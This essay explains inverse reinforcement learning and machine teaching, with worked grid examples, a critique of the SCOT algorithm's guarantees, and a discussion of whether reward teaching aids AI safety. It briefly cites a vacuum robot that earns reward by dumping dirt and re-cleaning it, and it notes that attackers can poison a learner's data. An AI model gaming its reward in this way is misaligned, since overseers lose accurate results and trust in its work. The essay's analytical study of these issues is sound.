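# Does teaching a learner to recover a reward function help make AI safe?

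## Reward functions, learning from behaviour, and teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes an agent's behaviour and infers what the agent is trying to achieve. The program expresses this as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. IRL interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because most people find it easier to act on their wishes than to write them down as numbers. A smaller body of work studies how to teach such a program. A teacher who knows how the learner reasons can choose what to show it, and a few good examples may then convey a reward function that hundreds of ordinary ones would leave in doubt. It is an open question whether this makes AI systems safer or only quicker to train.

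Suppose a household robot carries drinks, and its owner wants it to keep full mugs away from a pale rug. She gives it two demonstrations. In the first, she carries a full mug from the sofa to the kitchen and walks round the rug, although crossing it would be shorter. In the second, she makes the same trip empty-handed and walks straight across. The first trip alone could mean that the robot should never go on the rug, but the two together suggest that she wants to avoid spills. A hundred more trips with a full mug would not have shown which explanation was right, so it mattered which examples she chose. The robot also had to assume that she knew the shorter route, was paying attention, and wasn't walking round the rug for exercise.

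### States, policies and rewards

Most work on IRL models such a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves step by step from one state to another and collects reward as it goes. The table attaches rewards to states, as Brown and Niekum (2019) do in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

| Term | Meaning | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | Everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next | On the rug, holding a full mug |
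| Action $a$ | Something the agent can do in a state | Step forward |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | Stepping forward from the sofa leads onto the rug |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | A number below 1 that shrinks later rewards | At $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost two steps away counts for 81% |
| Reward $R(s)$ | The number attached to a state | −1 for a square of bare floor |
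| Policy $\pi$ | A rule for what to do in each state | Go round with a full mug, otherwise go straight |
| Value $V^{\pi}(s)$ | The expected discounted total from $s$ onward under $\pi$ | −3.44 at the sofa with a full mug |
| Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ | The same total if the agent first takes $a$ and then follows $\pi$ | −10 for stepping onto the rug with a full mug |

A reward function that listed every state of a real house separately would be very long. Researchers usually shorten it by assuming the reward is linear in features: $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists a few measurable facts about the state and $w$ holds one weight for each. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this assumption for tasks such as driving, where a person trades off several aims and would struggle to write down how much each one matters.

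Two features with one pair of weights can account for both mug demonstrations. The first feature equals 1 on every square outside the kitchen and represents time spent. The second equals 1 when the robot is on the rug with a full mug. Suppose the weights are −1 and −9, the kitchen is worth 0 for as long as the robot stays there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the rug is one square wide and the way round takes three squares of floor, crossing with a full mug comes to −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, while going round comes to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73 = −3.44, so going round is better. When the robot is empty-handed, crossing comes to only −1.9, so crossing is better.

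Brown and Niekum do not regard linearity as restrictive, since a feature can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one. This is mathematically correct, but somebody still has to pick the features, and if nobody included "full mug on rug", no weights could express what the owner wants. *Data for IRL*, a research summary about learning human values from behaviour, describes an agent that fetches a key from one corner and then opens a chest in another. With no feature for holding the key, a standard IRL method put reward along the path and missed the link between key and chest.

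### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as recovering the reward function from optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process, and later work adopted this definition. They called its central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that every policy is optimal under a large set of rewards, and observing the policy doesn't show which of them is the true one. The difficulty remains, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that no method recovers the exact reward and look for weaker kinds of success.

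In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) traced the ambiguity to three causes, some of which matter much more than others.

A constant reward function is the crudest one that fits the observed behaviour. If every state has the same reward, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, including the one the learner observes. A reward of zero everywhere fits the owner's two trips and would fit any others she made, so no amount of data can rule it out. In practice, IRL methods avoid such an answer when a better one exists.

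Units are another cause, but a learner that gets them wrong loses nothing. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all Q-values by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. Adding a constant $c$ to every state's reward doesn't change the best action either, because it adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy. In the mug example, adding 1 everywhere raises the two totals from −10 and −3.44 to 0 and 6.56, and the gap between them doesn't change. Amin and Singh prove that this holds in every environment, and compare it to counting money in dollars or in cents.

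The remaining ambiguity, which can do harm, is between rewards that differ in substance but recommend the same behaviour in the situation at hand. With the time weight at −1, any spill weight below about −1.71 sends the robot round the rug, so weights of −2 and −9 are indistinguishable in this house. In a house where the way round takes ten squares, a robot with a spill weight of −2 carries the full mug across the rug, while one with a weight of −9 still goes round. Amin and Singh show that a learner can reduce this kind of ambiguity, and sometimes remove it, by watching the same agent in several well-chosen environments.

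How much the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between using IRL to imitate an expert and using it to learn what a person actually values. A false reward is acceptable for imitation if it helps the machine imitate well, but not for learning someone's values. Alignment mostly requires learning values, yet much of the technical literature measures success by imitation.

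### People who make mistakes

So far the owner has never put a foot wrong. An IRL method has to assume something about how behaviour relates to reward, an assumption that Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model, and the simplest one is an error-free demonstrator who always takes an optimal action. Real people slip. The most popular way to allow for this is to treat them as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

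$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q^{*}$ is the Q-value under optimal play from the next step on, and the sum runs over all actions available to the person in that state. The parameter $\beta$ sets how noisy the choices are. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, so behaviour gives no information about the reward. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the person always picks the best action, like the error-free demonstrator. In between, the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. With the totals above (−3.44 for going round, −10 for crossing), an owner with $\beta = 0.1$ goes round about 66 times in 100, and one with $\beta = 1$ nearly always does.

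The formula also leaves the units of reward undetermined. Doubling all the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same, so a learner cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences unless it fixes either $\beta$ or the scale of the rewards beforehand. Much of the training of AI systems on human feedback uses the same choice model, with people comparing outputs and a program fitting a reward to their judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual version of the model sets $\beta$ to 1.

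A single noise parameter is a crude model of human error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful but points out that it isn't the only plausible account of noisy choice, and argues for richer models of how people decide. A more serious problem is that many human errors are systematic. A person who habitually discounts next week, or who overrates her own luck, errs in the same direction every time, and a learner that expects random errors will mistake the habit for a preference. This is an example of misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's model of people and how they behave. An obvious remedy would be to learn a person's errors and values together from the same behaviour, but that runs into an impossibility result.

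### Teaching as the inverse of learning

Machine teaching reverses the usual learning problem of finding a model from data. The teacher already has the model and looks for data that will lead a particular learner to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, where points below it have one label and points above it have another. To place the cut-off within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen labelled points. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two points, one just on either side of it, whatever the accuracy required.

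In general form, the teacher solves this problem:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat{\theta}) \le \epsilon, \quad \hat{\theta} = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

$D$ is the training set, and its cost is often its size. $\hat{\theta}$ is the model the learner builds from it. The risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted, and $\epsilon$ is the largest shortfall the teacher will accept.

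Brown and Niekum applied this to IRL. The training set becomes a set of demonstrations, and the risk becomes the reward that the teacher would lose, by her own true reward function, if the learner acted on its inferred one. This avoids the non-uniqueness problem because the learner only has to find some member of the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal. Each demonstrated choice adds a linear inequality on the weights, which narrows that set and makes an efficient teaching algorithm possible. The drawback is that a spill weight of −2 is as acceptable as one of −9, as long as the house stays the same.

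Zhu and colleagues explain why a teacher who already has the answer may still need to teach. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock cannot transfer the boundary directly into a student's head, and has to teach it through samples. They also mention teachers who know exactly what behaviour they want but cannot state it in the learner's terms. The mug owner is in that position. But a teaching algorithm like Brown and Niekum's takes the true reward as its input, and anyone who could supply that input could copy it straight into the robot. If teaching is to help with values that nobody can write down, people will have to choose good demonstrations by their own judgement, without the algorithm.

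Teaching also depends heavily on knowing the learner. Zhu and colleagues show this with learners that fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$. An ordinary least-squares learner gets the slope right from a single point on the line, but a learner that uses ridge regression, which pulls estimates toward zero, does not. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the pull has strength 1. Given the point (1, 2), which is on the line, the ridge learner estimates a slope of 1. To teach it a slope of 2, the teacher has to show it (1, 4), which is well off the line. So a lesson made for one learner can mislead another, even when every example in it is true. The same mathematics describes data poisoning, where an attacker alters training data so that the learner ends up with a model the attacker chose.

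### What would make teaching relevant to safety

An efficient way to convey a reward could be excellent engineering but have little to do with safety. Three tests help show whether a method is relevant to safety.

One test is whether teaching lowers the chance that a system pursues the wrong objective. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list faulty objectives among the hazards of advanced AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, since a strong system may exploit its designers' mistakes. Teaching passes this test only if it brings the learned reward closer to what people want, in the conditions where the system will work and with the kind of demonstrations people actually give.

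Another question is whether teaching a learner to recover a reward function lets people check its objective. A robot that behaves well in its owner's living room could have any of many reward functions, and she would want to know which one before lending it to a neighbour.

The last question is whether teaching a learner to recover a reward function does more than make systems more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. A robot that learns from two demonstrations is a better product than one that needs two hundred, but it will learn a bad objective just as fast as a good one.

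The favourable view is that teaching helps make AI safe because it can guarantee a reward that yields the right policy, and because, as Brown and Niekum suggest, a machine could use the same method to convey its own objectives to people through a few telling examples. The sceptical view is that it does not help make AI safe. Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, gives preference learning one point out of ten for helping to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, and holds that aligning one system with one person is not enough to prevent them. A third view is that the answer depends entirely on how the learner models the human. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) showed that a learner with the wrong model can do worse than one that ignores behaviour altogether, while a learner with the right model can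 learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

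## How to teach a reward with the fewest demonstrations

Each choice that an error-free demonstrator makes rules out half of the directions in which the reward weights could point. To keep a lesson short, a teacher looks for a few choices that together rule out every reward except those that produce the right behaviour. An algorithm from 2019 finds such lessons for small grid worlds in about a second, and it did well in its authors' tests. But their bound on the length of the lessons is wrong, and their argument that the learner will then act correctly has a gap.

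### From a choice to an inequality

When a reward is linear in features, the value of an action depends on what the agent will run into and on how much each of those things matters. Expected discounted feature counts describe what the agent will run into:

$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right]$$

The vector $\mu(s,a)$ has one entry per feature. Each entry is the expected amount of that feature the agent collects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$, with later amounts discounted. Multiplying each entry by its feature's weight and adding the results gives the Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = w \cdot \mu(s,a)$.

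Now suppose the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$. If she makes no mistakes, no alternative $b$ has a higher Q-value, so

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } b.$$

This is a half-space constraint, meaning the true weights lie on a flat surface through the origin or on one side of it.

The mug owner's two trips each give one inequality. With a full mug, she goes round the rug, which takes 3.439 discounted units of time and has no risk of a spill, so its counts are (3.439, 0). Crossing would take 1.9 units of time but put the full mug over the rug one step later, so its counts are (1.9, 0.9). The difference is (1.539, −0.9), which gives $w_{\text{spill}} \le 1.71\, w_{\text{time}}$. With the time weight at −1, this is the threshold of −1.71 from the previous section. On the empty-handed trip, she crosses, with counts (1.9, 0), instead of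 going round, with counts (3.439, 0), which gives $w_{\text{time}} \le 0$.

If the teacher showed the best action in every state, the learner could write down the inequality for each state and each alternative action. The weights that satisfy all these inequalities form the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. This class is a cone with its tip at the origin, because any positive multiple of a weight vector that satisfies the inequalities also satisfies them.

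To compute $\mu(s,b)$ in this derivation, the learner has to know what the demonstrator would have done after an action she didn't take. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, object that earlier work on teaching assumes the learner knows the teacher's whole policy or can sample from it, which is often unrealistic. Their learner avoids this assumption by solving for the state values directly and working out the reward from those.

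### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate the equivalence class with a grid small enough to solve by hand. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The discount factor is 0.9. White cells have weight $w_0$ and the grey cell has weight $w_1$. The exit is a white cell that ends the episode.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
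| **Top** | Exit (white) | Grey | White |
| **Bottom** | White | White | White |

The teacher's policy is to avoid the grey cell. From the top right, she goes down, along the bottom row and up to the exit, even though the route through the grey cell is shorter.

Her route visits five white cells, so its counts are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.095 of white and 0 of grey. The short route has 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 of white and 0.9 of grey. The difference is (2.285, −0.9), and dividing by 0.9 gives

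$$w_1 \le 2.539\, w_0.$$

In the bottom left cell she goes straight up to the exit, which gives a discounted count of white cells of 1.9. If she had walked into the wall first and then gone up, the count would have been 2.71. The difference is −0.81. Her path must be worth at least as much as the alternative, so $-0.81w_0 \ge 0$, which means $w_0 \le 0$.

The grid has fifteen such comparisons, three for each of the five cells where she has to act. The other thirteen either repeat one of these two inequalities or follow from them. The class therefore contains exactly the rewards under which she gains nothing by staying on white cells and the grey cell is at least about two and a half times as bad as a white one.

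How much a learner can infer about the reward from a single demonstration depends on where the demonstration starts. If the reward has two weights, the rewards still possible form a wedge of directions, and the wedge's angle can measure the remaining uncertainty.

| Start of the demonstration | What the learner can infer | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | $w_0 \le 0$ | 180° |
| Grey cell | $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 0.1\, w_0$ | 84.3° |
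| Bottom middle or bottom right | $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le w_0$ | 45° |
| Top right | $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le 2.539\, w_0$ | 21.5°, the whole class |

A learner that has seen only a demonstration from the bottom row might settle on weights of (−1, −2). It would then behave perfectly on the bottom row, but from the top right it would cut through the grey cell, because that route totals −1 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −3.61 and the route around totals −4.095. More demonstrations from the bottom row wouldn't correct this, but a single one from the top right would. That is the only place where the teacher gives up a shorter route to avoid the grey cell, so her choice there shows how large the cell's penalty is.

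### Shrinking the volume of uncertainty

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first teaching algorithm based on these inequalities. The algorithm samples random weight vectors from a box, for example all weights between −1 and 1, and computes the fraction that satisfy every inequality so far. This fraction estimates the volume of rewards that remain possible. The algorithm then adds the demonstration that shrinks the fraction most, and repeats.

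The algorithm chose sensible demonstrations. In one task, where dark squares carried a larger penalty than light ones, it needed only one demonstration, which started where the long path over light squares was only slightly better than the short path over dark ones. Across four navigation tasks, learners who saw demonstrations from random starting points needed roughly 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

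Brown and Niekum found three faults in measuring progress by volume. The first is that the teacher must choose the volume at which the algorithm stops, and the right threshold differs from task to task. In the six-cell grid, the 45° wedge fills 12.5% of the box, so if the teacher tells the algorithm to stop below 15%, it will accept the poor demonstration from the bottom row. If she sets the limit at 4%, it will never stop, because the full class fills 4.9%. The volume also doesn't measure how much reward the learner would lose by acting on a wrong guess.

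Ties cause a worse problem. Suppose the grid also had red cells, and that from some cell a route over white and a route over grey were equally good. A teacher who demonstrates both gives the learner two opposite inequalities, $w \cdot d \ge 0$ and $w \cdot d \le 0$, where $d$ is the difference in feature counts. Together they imply $w \cdot d = 0$. With three weights this is a plane, which has no volume, so the estimate drops to zero and the algorithm stops, although neither route has given any information about red cells. Brown and Niekum show a grid where this happens, and the algorithm estimates that no uncertainty remains even though the learner has never seen what to do in the top right corner.

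The remaining fault is that volumes are hard to estimate when there are many features. Computing them exactly is intractable, and random sampling becomes unreliable because the relevant region is a tiny part of the box. If the region takes up less than a millionth of the box, a sample of 100,000 points will usually miss it, and the algorithm will again report that no uncertainty is left.

### Covering the constraints instead

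Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not measure volume at all. It lists the inequalities that define the class and looks for demonstrations that between them supply every one. It takes five steps:

1. Compute the optimal policy from the true reward, and the feature counts $\mu(s,a)$ for every state and action under that policy.
2. Write down all the half-space constraints that define the policy's equivalence class.
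3. Remove the redundant ones. For each constraint, a linear programme checks whether the others already imply it.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each possible starting state, and note which constraints each candidate supplies.
5. Pick the candidate that supplies the most constraints still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

In the six-cell grid, step 3 reduces fifteen constraints to two. The demonstration from the top right supplies both, so one demonstration is enough. Ties cause no problem here, because the two opposite inequalities from a tie are handled like any other constraints.

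Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. An inverse reinforcement learner inferred a reward from each algorithm's demonstrations. Policy loss is how much true reward the learner loses by acting on the reward it inferred.

| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | States with a wrong action | Seconds to find the lesson |
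|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs from the optimal policy | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method's lessons are shorter only because it stops too soon. Its best run took almost three hours per grid and still left the learner acting wrongly in nearly a fifth of the states. SCOT took under a second and left almost no errors. SCOT's lesson covers about a fifth of the 81 cells, and the learner infers how to act in the others.

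The row for random pairs shows that random sampling used almost as few pairs as SCOT, about 18 compared with about 17, although Brown and Niekum write that SCOT significantly reduces the number. But the learner errs in 10% of states with the random pairs and in only 0.7% with SCOT's. Most of the extra errors lose little reward, as the loss of 0.015 shows, so on these grids careful teaching mainly removes small mistakes. In a task where one rare state matters enormously, the same 10% error rate could cause a large loss.

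Brown and Niekum also used SCOT's lessons as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions, on 100 random 10×10 grids. A learner that always asked about the state where it risked losing the most did nearly as well as one given SCOT's lessons. A learner that asked about the state where it was least sure of the right action ended up no better than one that asked at random. So a teacher who already knows the reward has only a small advantage over a learner that asks good questions, at least in grids of this kind.

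### Two guarantees, one of them wrong

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a "(1 − 1/e)-approximation" to the smallest complete lesson, where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. This can't be right as stated, because no complete lesson can be smaller than the smallest one, and the figure applies to a different problem.

A short argument shows where it comes from. Suppose there are $n$ constraints to supply and the shortest complete lesson has $k$ demonstrations. Whatever is still missing at any moment, those $k$ demonstrations would supply all of it, so at least one of them supplies a $k$-th part or more. The greedy rule in step 5 picks something at least as good. After $t$ picks, the number of constraints still missing is therefore at most

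$$n\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{t} < n\, e^{-t/k}.$$

Setting $t = k$ leaves fewer than $n/e$ constraints missing, so $k$ greedy demonstrations supply at least 63% of them, the standard 1 − 1/e bound. A lesson is complete when fewer than one constraint is missing, which the formula guarantees only at $t = k \ln n$. With 40 constraints and a shortest lesson of 5 demonstrations, five greedy picks supply at least 26 constraints, but the formula guarantees a complete lesson only after 19 picks.

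The greedy rule can choose more demonstrations than necessary, even with only six constraints. Suppose demonstration A supplies constraints 1, 2 and 3, B supplies 4, 5 and 6, and C supplies 2, 3, 4 and 5. A and B together are a complete lesson. The greedy rule takes C first because it supplies the most constraints, then needs both A and B for constraints 1 and 6, so it uses three demonstrations instead of two. With 30 constraints, similar overlaps can make the greedy lesson twice as long as necessary. The claim is therefore false even if it is read generously, as a promise that the lesson is at most 1/0.63 = 1.58 times as long as the shortest. These are abstract covering problems, and real tasks may rarely produce such overlaps, but Brown and Niekum's proof doesn't show that they never do.

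*Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies actions without inferring a reward. Finding the shortest lesson for this learner is as hard as the general covering problem, so there is probably no efficient way to find it. A greedy method produces a lesson that is longer than the shortest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

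Cakmak and Lopes had earlier applied the 63% figure to a quantity it does suit, the volume of rewards a lesson removes. By that measure, a greedy lesson removes at least 63% as much as the best lesson with the same number of demonstrations. Their formula actually uses the negative of the volume that remains, which, taken literally, would make the greedy lesson better than the best one. Even the correct version is a weak assurance about behaviour, since the rewards that remain may include every one that leads to disaster.

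For safety, a guarantee that the lesson is short matters less than a guarantee that a learner who has received every constraint will behave as the teacher wants. A lesson with 19 demonstrations where 5 would have done wastes the teacher's time, but it still supplies every constraint. Brown and Niekum argue that three common kinds of inverse reinforcement learner will behave as the teacher wants once they have every constraint, if the demonstrations are free of error. Their argument rests on a proposition that a learner loses nothing by adopting any reward in the equivalence class, unless that reward is the same in every state.

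### Rewards on the edge of the class

In the six-cell grid, the weights (0, −1) are a counterexample. They give a reward of 0 on white cells and −1 on the grey cell. Both inequalities hold, since 0 ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ 0, and the reward is not constant. It belongs to the class, and the teacher's policy is optimal under it. But every other policy that stays off the grey cell is also optimal, including one that moves among the white cells forever and never reaches the exit. All of them earn a total of zero, the maximum possible.

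Suppose the true weights are (−1, −3). From the top right, the teacher's route scores −4.10, while a learner with weights (0, −1) that wanders forever scores −10. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent chooses at random among equally good actions, so this learner would eventually reach the exit by chance. Even then, its expected score from the top right is −8.78, more than twice as bad as the teacher's. The learner behaves badly even though the lesson was complete and free of error and the learner drew a permissible conclusion from it.

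The problem arises only on the edges of the class, where at least one inequality holds with equality. A learner that draws candidate rewards at random will almost never pick one there, which may be why SCOT did so well in the experiments. But linear programming typically returns a corner. If the weights have to lie between −1 and 1, the class in the six-cell grid is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1), and all three lie on these edges. A learner that uses linear programming will therefore typically pick an ambiguous reward unless its objective favours a clear margin between the best action and the others.

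Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the problem in *Value Alignment Verification*, which Niekum also co-wrote. Using the same kind of grid, they point out that the class includes the reward of zero everywhere and the reward with no penalty for white cells, neither of which reliably leads to the intended policy. To test a robot, they use a stricter set that excludes such rewards. Lopes and Melo's learner partly avoids the problem by requiring each demonstrated action to beat the alternatives by a fixed margin, but ties can remain in states the teacher didn't show.

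The gap is easy to repair and doesn't invalidate the method, but it does weaken the favourable view's claim to a guarantee. Supplying every constraint ensures that the intended behaviour is among the learner's best options, but a strict margin is needed to make it the only one.

### Teachers who watch the learner

SCOT selects all the demonstrations in advance and assumes that the learner will work out everything they imply. A driving instructor instead watches the student, notices that she can't park, and has her practise parking.

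Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built teachers of this kind. Their learner takes one demonstration at a time and adjusts its weights a little after each:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\mu_{\text{learner}} - \mu_{\text{demonstration}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the demonstration contains less driving on grass than the learner's own behaviour, the weight on grass goes down. An all-knowing teacher, who knows the learner's current weights and this rule, picks the demonstration that brings the next weights closest to the target.

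Under some conditions, such a teacher needs only on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations to bring the learner within $\epsilon$ of the desired performance. Each demonstration removes a fixed share of the error, so making the learner ten times more accurate takes a fixed number of extra demonstrations. These conditions are demanding, because the teacher must always have a demonstration that moves the weights in roughly the right direction, and the learner's reward model must be able to express what the teacher wants.

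Kamalaruban and colleagues also tested a more realistic "black-box" teacher, who doesn't know the learner's rule and regularly tests what it can do. This teacher demonstrates the task where the learner currently loses the most reward. In a simple driving simulator, the learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, so the teacher concentrated on grass, pedestrians and reserved lanes. The learner improved much faster than with randomly chosen demonstrations.

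In a second version of the same simulator, the teacher's reward favored driving in the reserved lane unless police were present. A learner with one weight for the lane and one for police cannot represent this, because the lane's value depends on whether police are there. The learner did badly on roads where this mattered, so the black-box teacher kept demonstrating them. The learner made no progress there and ended up performing worse overall than with random demonstrations. Targeting the learner's largest error wastes demonstrations when the learner cannot represent the correction. The problem went away once Kamalaruban and colleagues gave the learner a reward model that could combine features.

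Kamalaruban and colleagues also consider this kind of learner vulnerable to poisoned training data, because an attacker could steer it with a few well-chosen demonstrations as quickly as a teacher can.

In later work, *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) removed the teacher's need to know the learner's rule or the true reward function. Their teacher divides each demonstration's probability under her own policy by its probability under the learner's, and shows the demonstration with the highest ratio. If she would take each of three steps with certainty, and the learner would take them with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is 1/0.025 = 40. A demonstration that the learner would have produced anyway has a ratio near 1 and isn't worth showing. For a common type of inverse reinforcement learner, they proved that the error again shrinks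 by a fixed share at each teaching step.

This teacher still has to know the learner's policy, which in practice means watching it act many times from every starting point. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) limits the teacher to one observed attempt per round. The teacher chooses a situation, watches the learner handle it, and infers the learner's current reward from the attempt, in effect doing inverse reinforcement learning on the learner. It then picks a demonstration. In the driving simulator, the loss fell below 0.5 after 96 rounds with random demonstrations, 46 with this method, and 27 with a teacher who could see the learner's policy. A version using standard inference methods, not adapted to a learner that keeps changing, took 102 rounds, slightly worse than random, so an inaccurate estimate of the learner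 can cancel the benefit of teaching.

Zayanov and colleagues left SCOT out of their comparison because Yengera and colleagues had found it no better than random demonstrations in this simulator. They also note that SCOT doesn't order its demonstrations, which could matter a great deal to a learner that can't take in the whole set at once. SCOT's good results on grids came from a learner that weighs all the evidence together.

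### Many learners and many kinds of evidence

A single lesson may also have to serve several learners. Lopes and Melo studied how to teach classes whose learners differ in what they can do or in how much they discount the future. In one of their examples, pupils learn to add two-digit numbers. One pupil can hold the carried digit in her head, while another tends to forget it and should write it down. Both want the right answer, so they share a reward function, but their best procedures differ.

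Lopes and Melo proved that two learners can learn a reward from the same demonstrations only if the same policy is optimal for both. Where their optimal actions differ, a demonstration that is right for one will mislead the other, and a longer lesson doesn't help. Their algorithm gives the whole class the demonstrations that suit every learner and teaches the rest individually. On randomly generated tasks, this took 30% less effort than separate lessons with no loss in quality, but on the addition task, where the two procedures differ, it saved no effort. So demonstrations made for one robot may teach the wrong reward to a robot with a different body, even if their owner wants the same thing from both.

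*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the set-cover approach to several environments and other kinds of evidence. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory, or press an emergency stop. If the teacher makes no errors, each of these yields inequalities of the same form as before, using the feature counts of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The algorithm first selects a few environments that together can produce all the constraints, and then selects the feedback within those environments that takes the least effort to give.

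The best kind of feedback depends on how much of it there is. With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because one demonstration compares the chosen action with every alternative at every step, while a comparison gives a single inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them further, because they can rank two bad routes, while a demonstration shows only that the best route beats the others. For example, the mug owner will never demonstrate a spill, but she can tell the robot that coffee on the rug is worse than coffee on the kitchen tiles.

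Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm on two families of 50 small maps, keeping 10 maps in each family for evaluation. On these unseen maps, the learned reward led to no loss in the plain grid worlds and almost none in the lava world. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left a clear loss in both. Demonstrations from four or five maps were usually enough in the plain grids, whereas emergency stops in the lava world needed about twelve maps. When the teacher chose feedback at random in the lava world, stops taught more than comparisons did, because people press the button just before the robot enters the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch it.

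The unseen maps came from the same generator as the others, so this is a mild test of whether a reward still works in new conditions. The teacher in these experiments knows the true weights, knows how every training map works, and never makes a mistake. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

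## The case that teaching a reward matters for safety

People who think teaching matters for safety point to people like the mug owner, who can act on her wishes but can't state them as numbers. A machine can serve her only if she can convey those wishes to it, so on this view alignment is partly a communication problem.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the robot with an employee. An employee has his own wishes, so an employer has to find incentives that make him work toward the firm's goals. A robot has no wishes of its own, they argue, so misalignment comes entirely from what the human knows and the robot doesn't. This assumes that a machine will pursue whatever objective its designers convey. But even people who reject that assumption can accept that a badly conveyed objective is one way to fail. For example, a vacuum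 robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Ordinary behaviour is often a poor way to convey an objective. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches doesn't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would point these things out, answer questions and let the robot try, even if its first attempts failed. Standard IRL doesn't model this kind of teaching, because it assumes that the person is simply doing the task.

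### A game with one payoff

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model alignment as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later researchers usually call such games assistance games. At the start, chance draws a reward parameter $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The best pair of policies maximises

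$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

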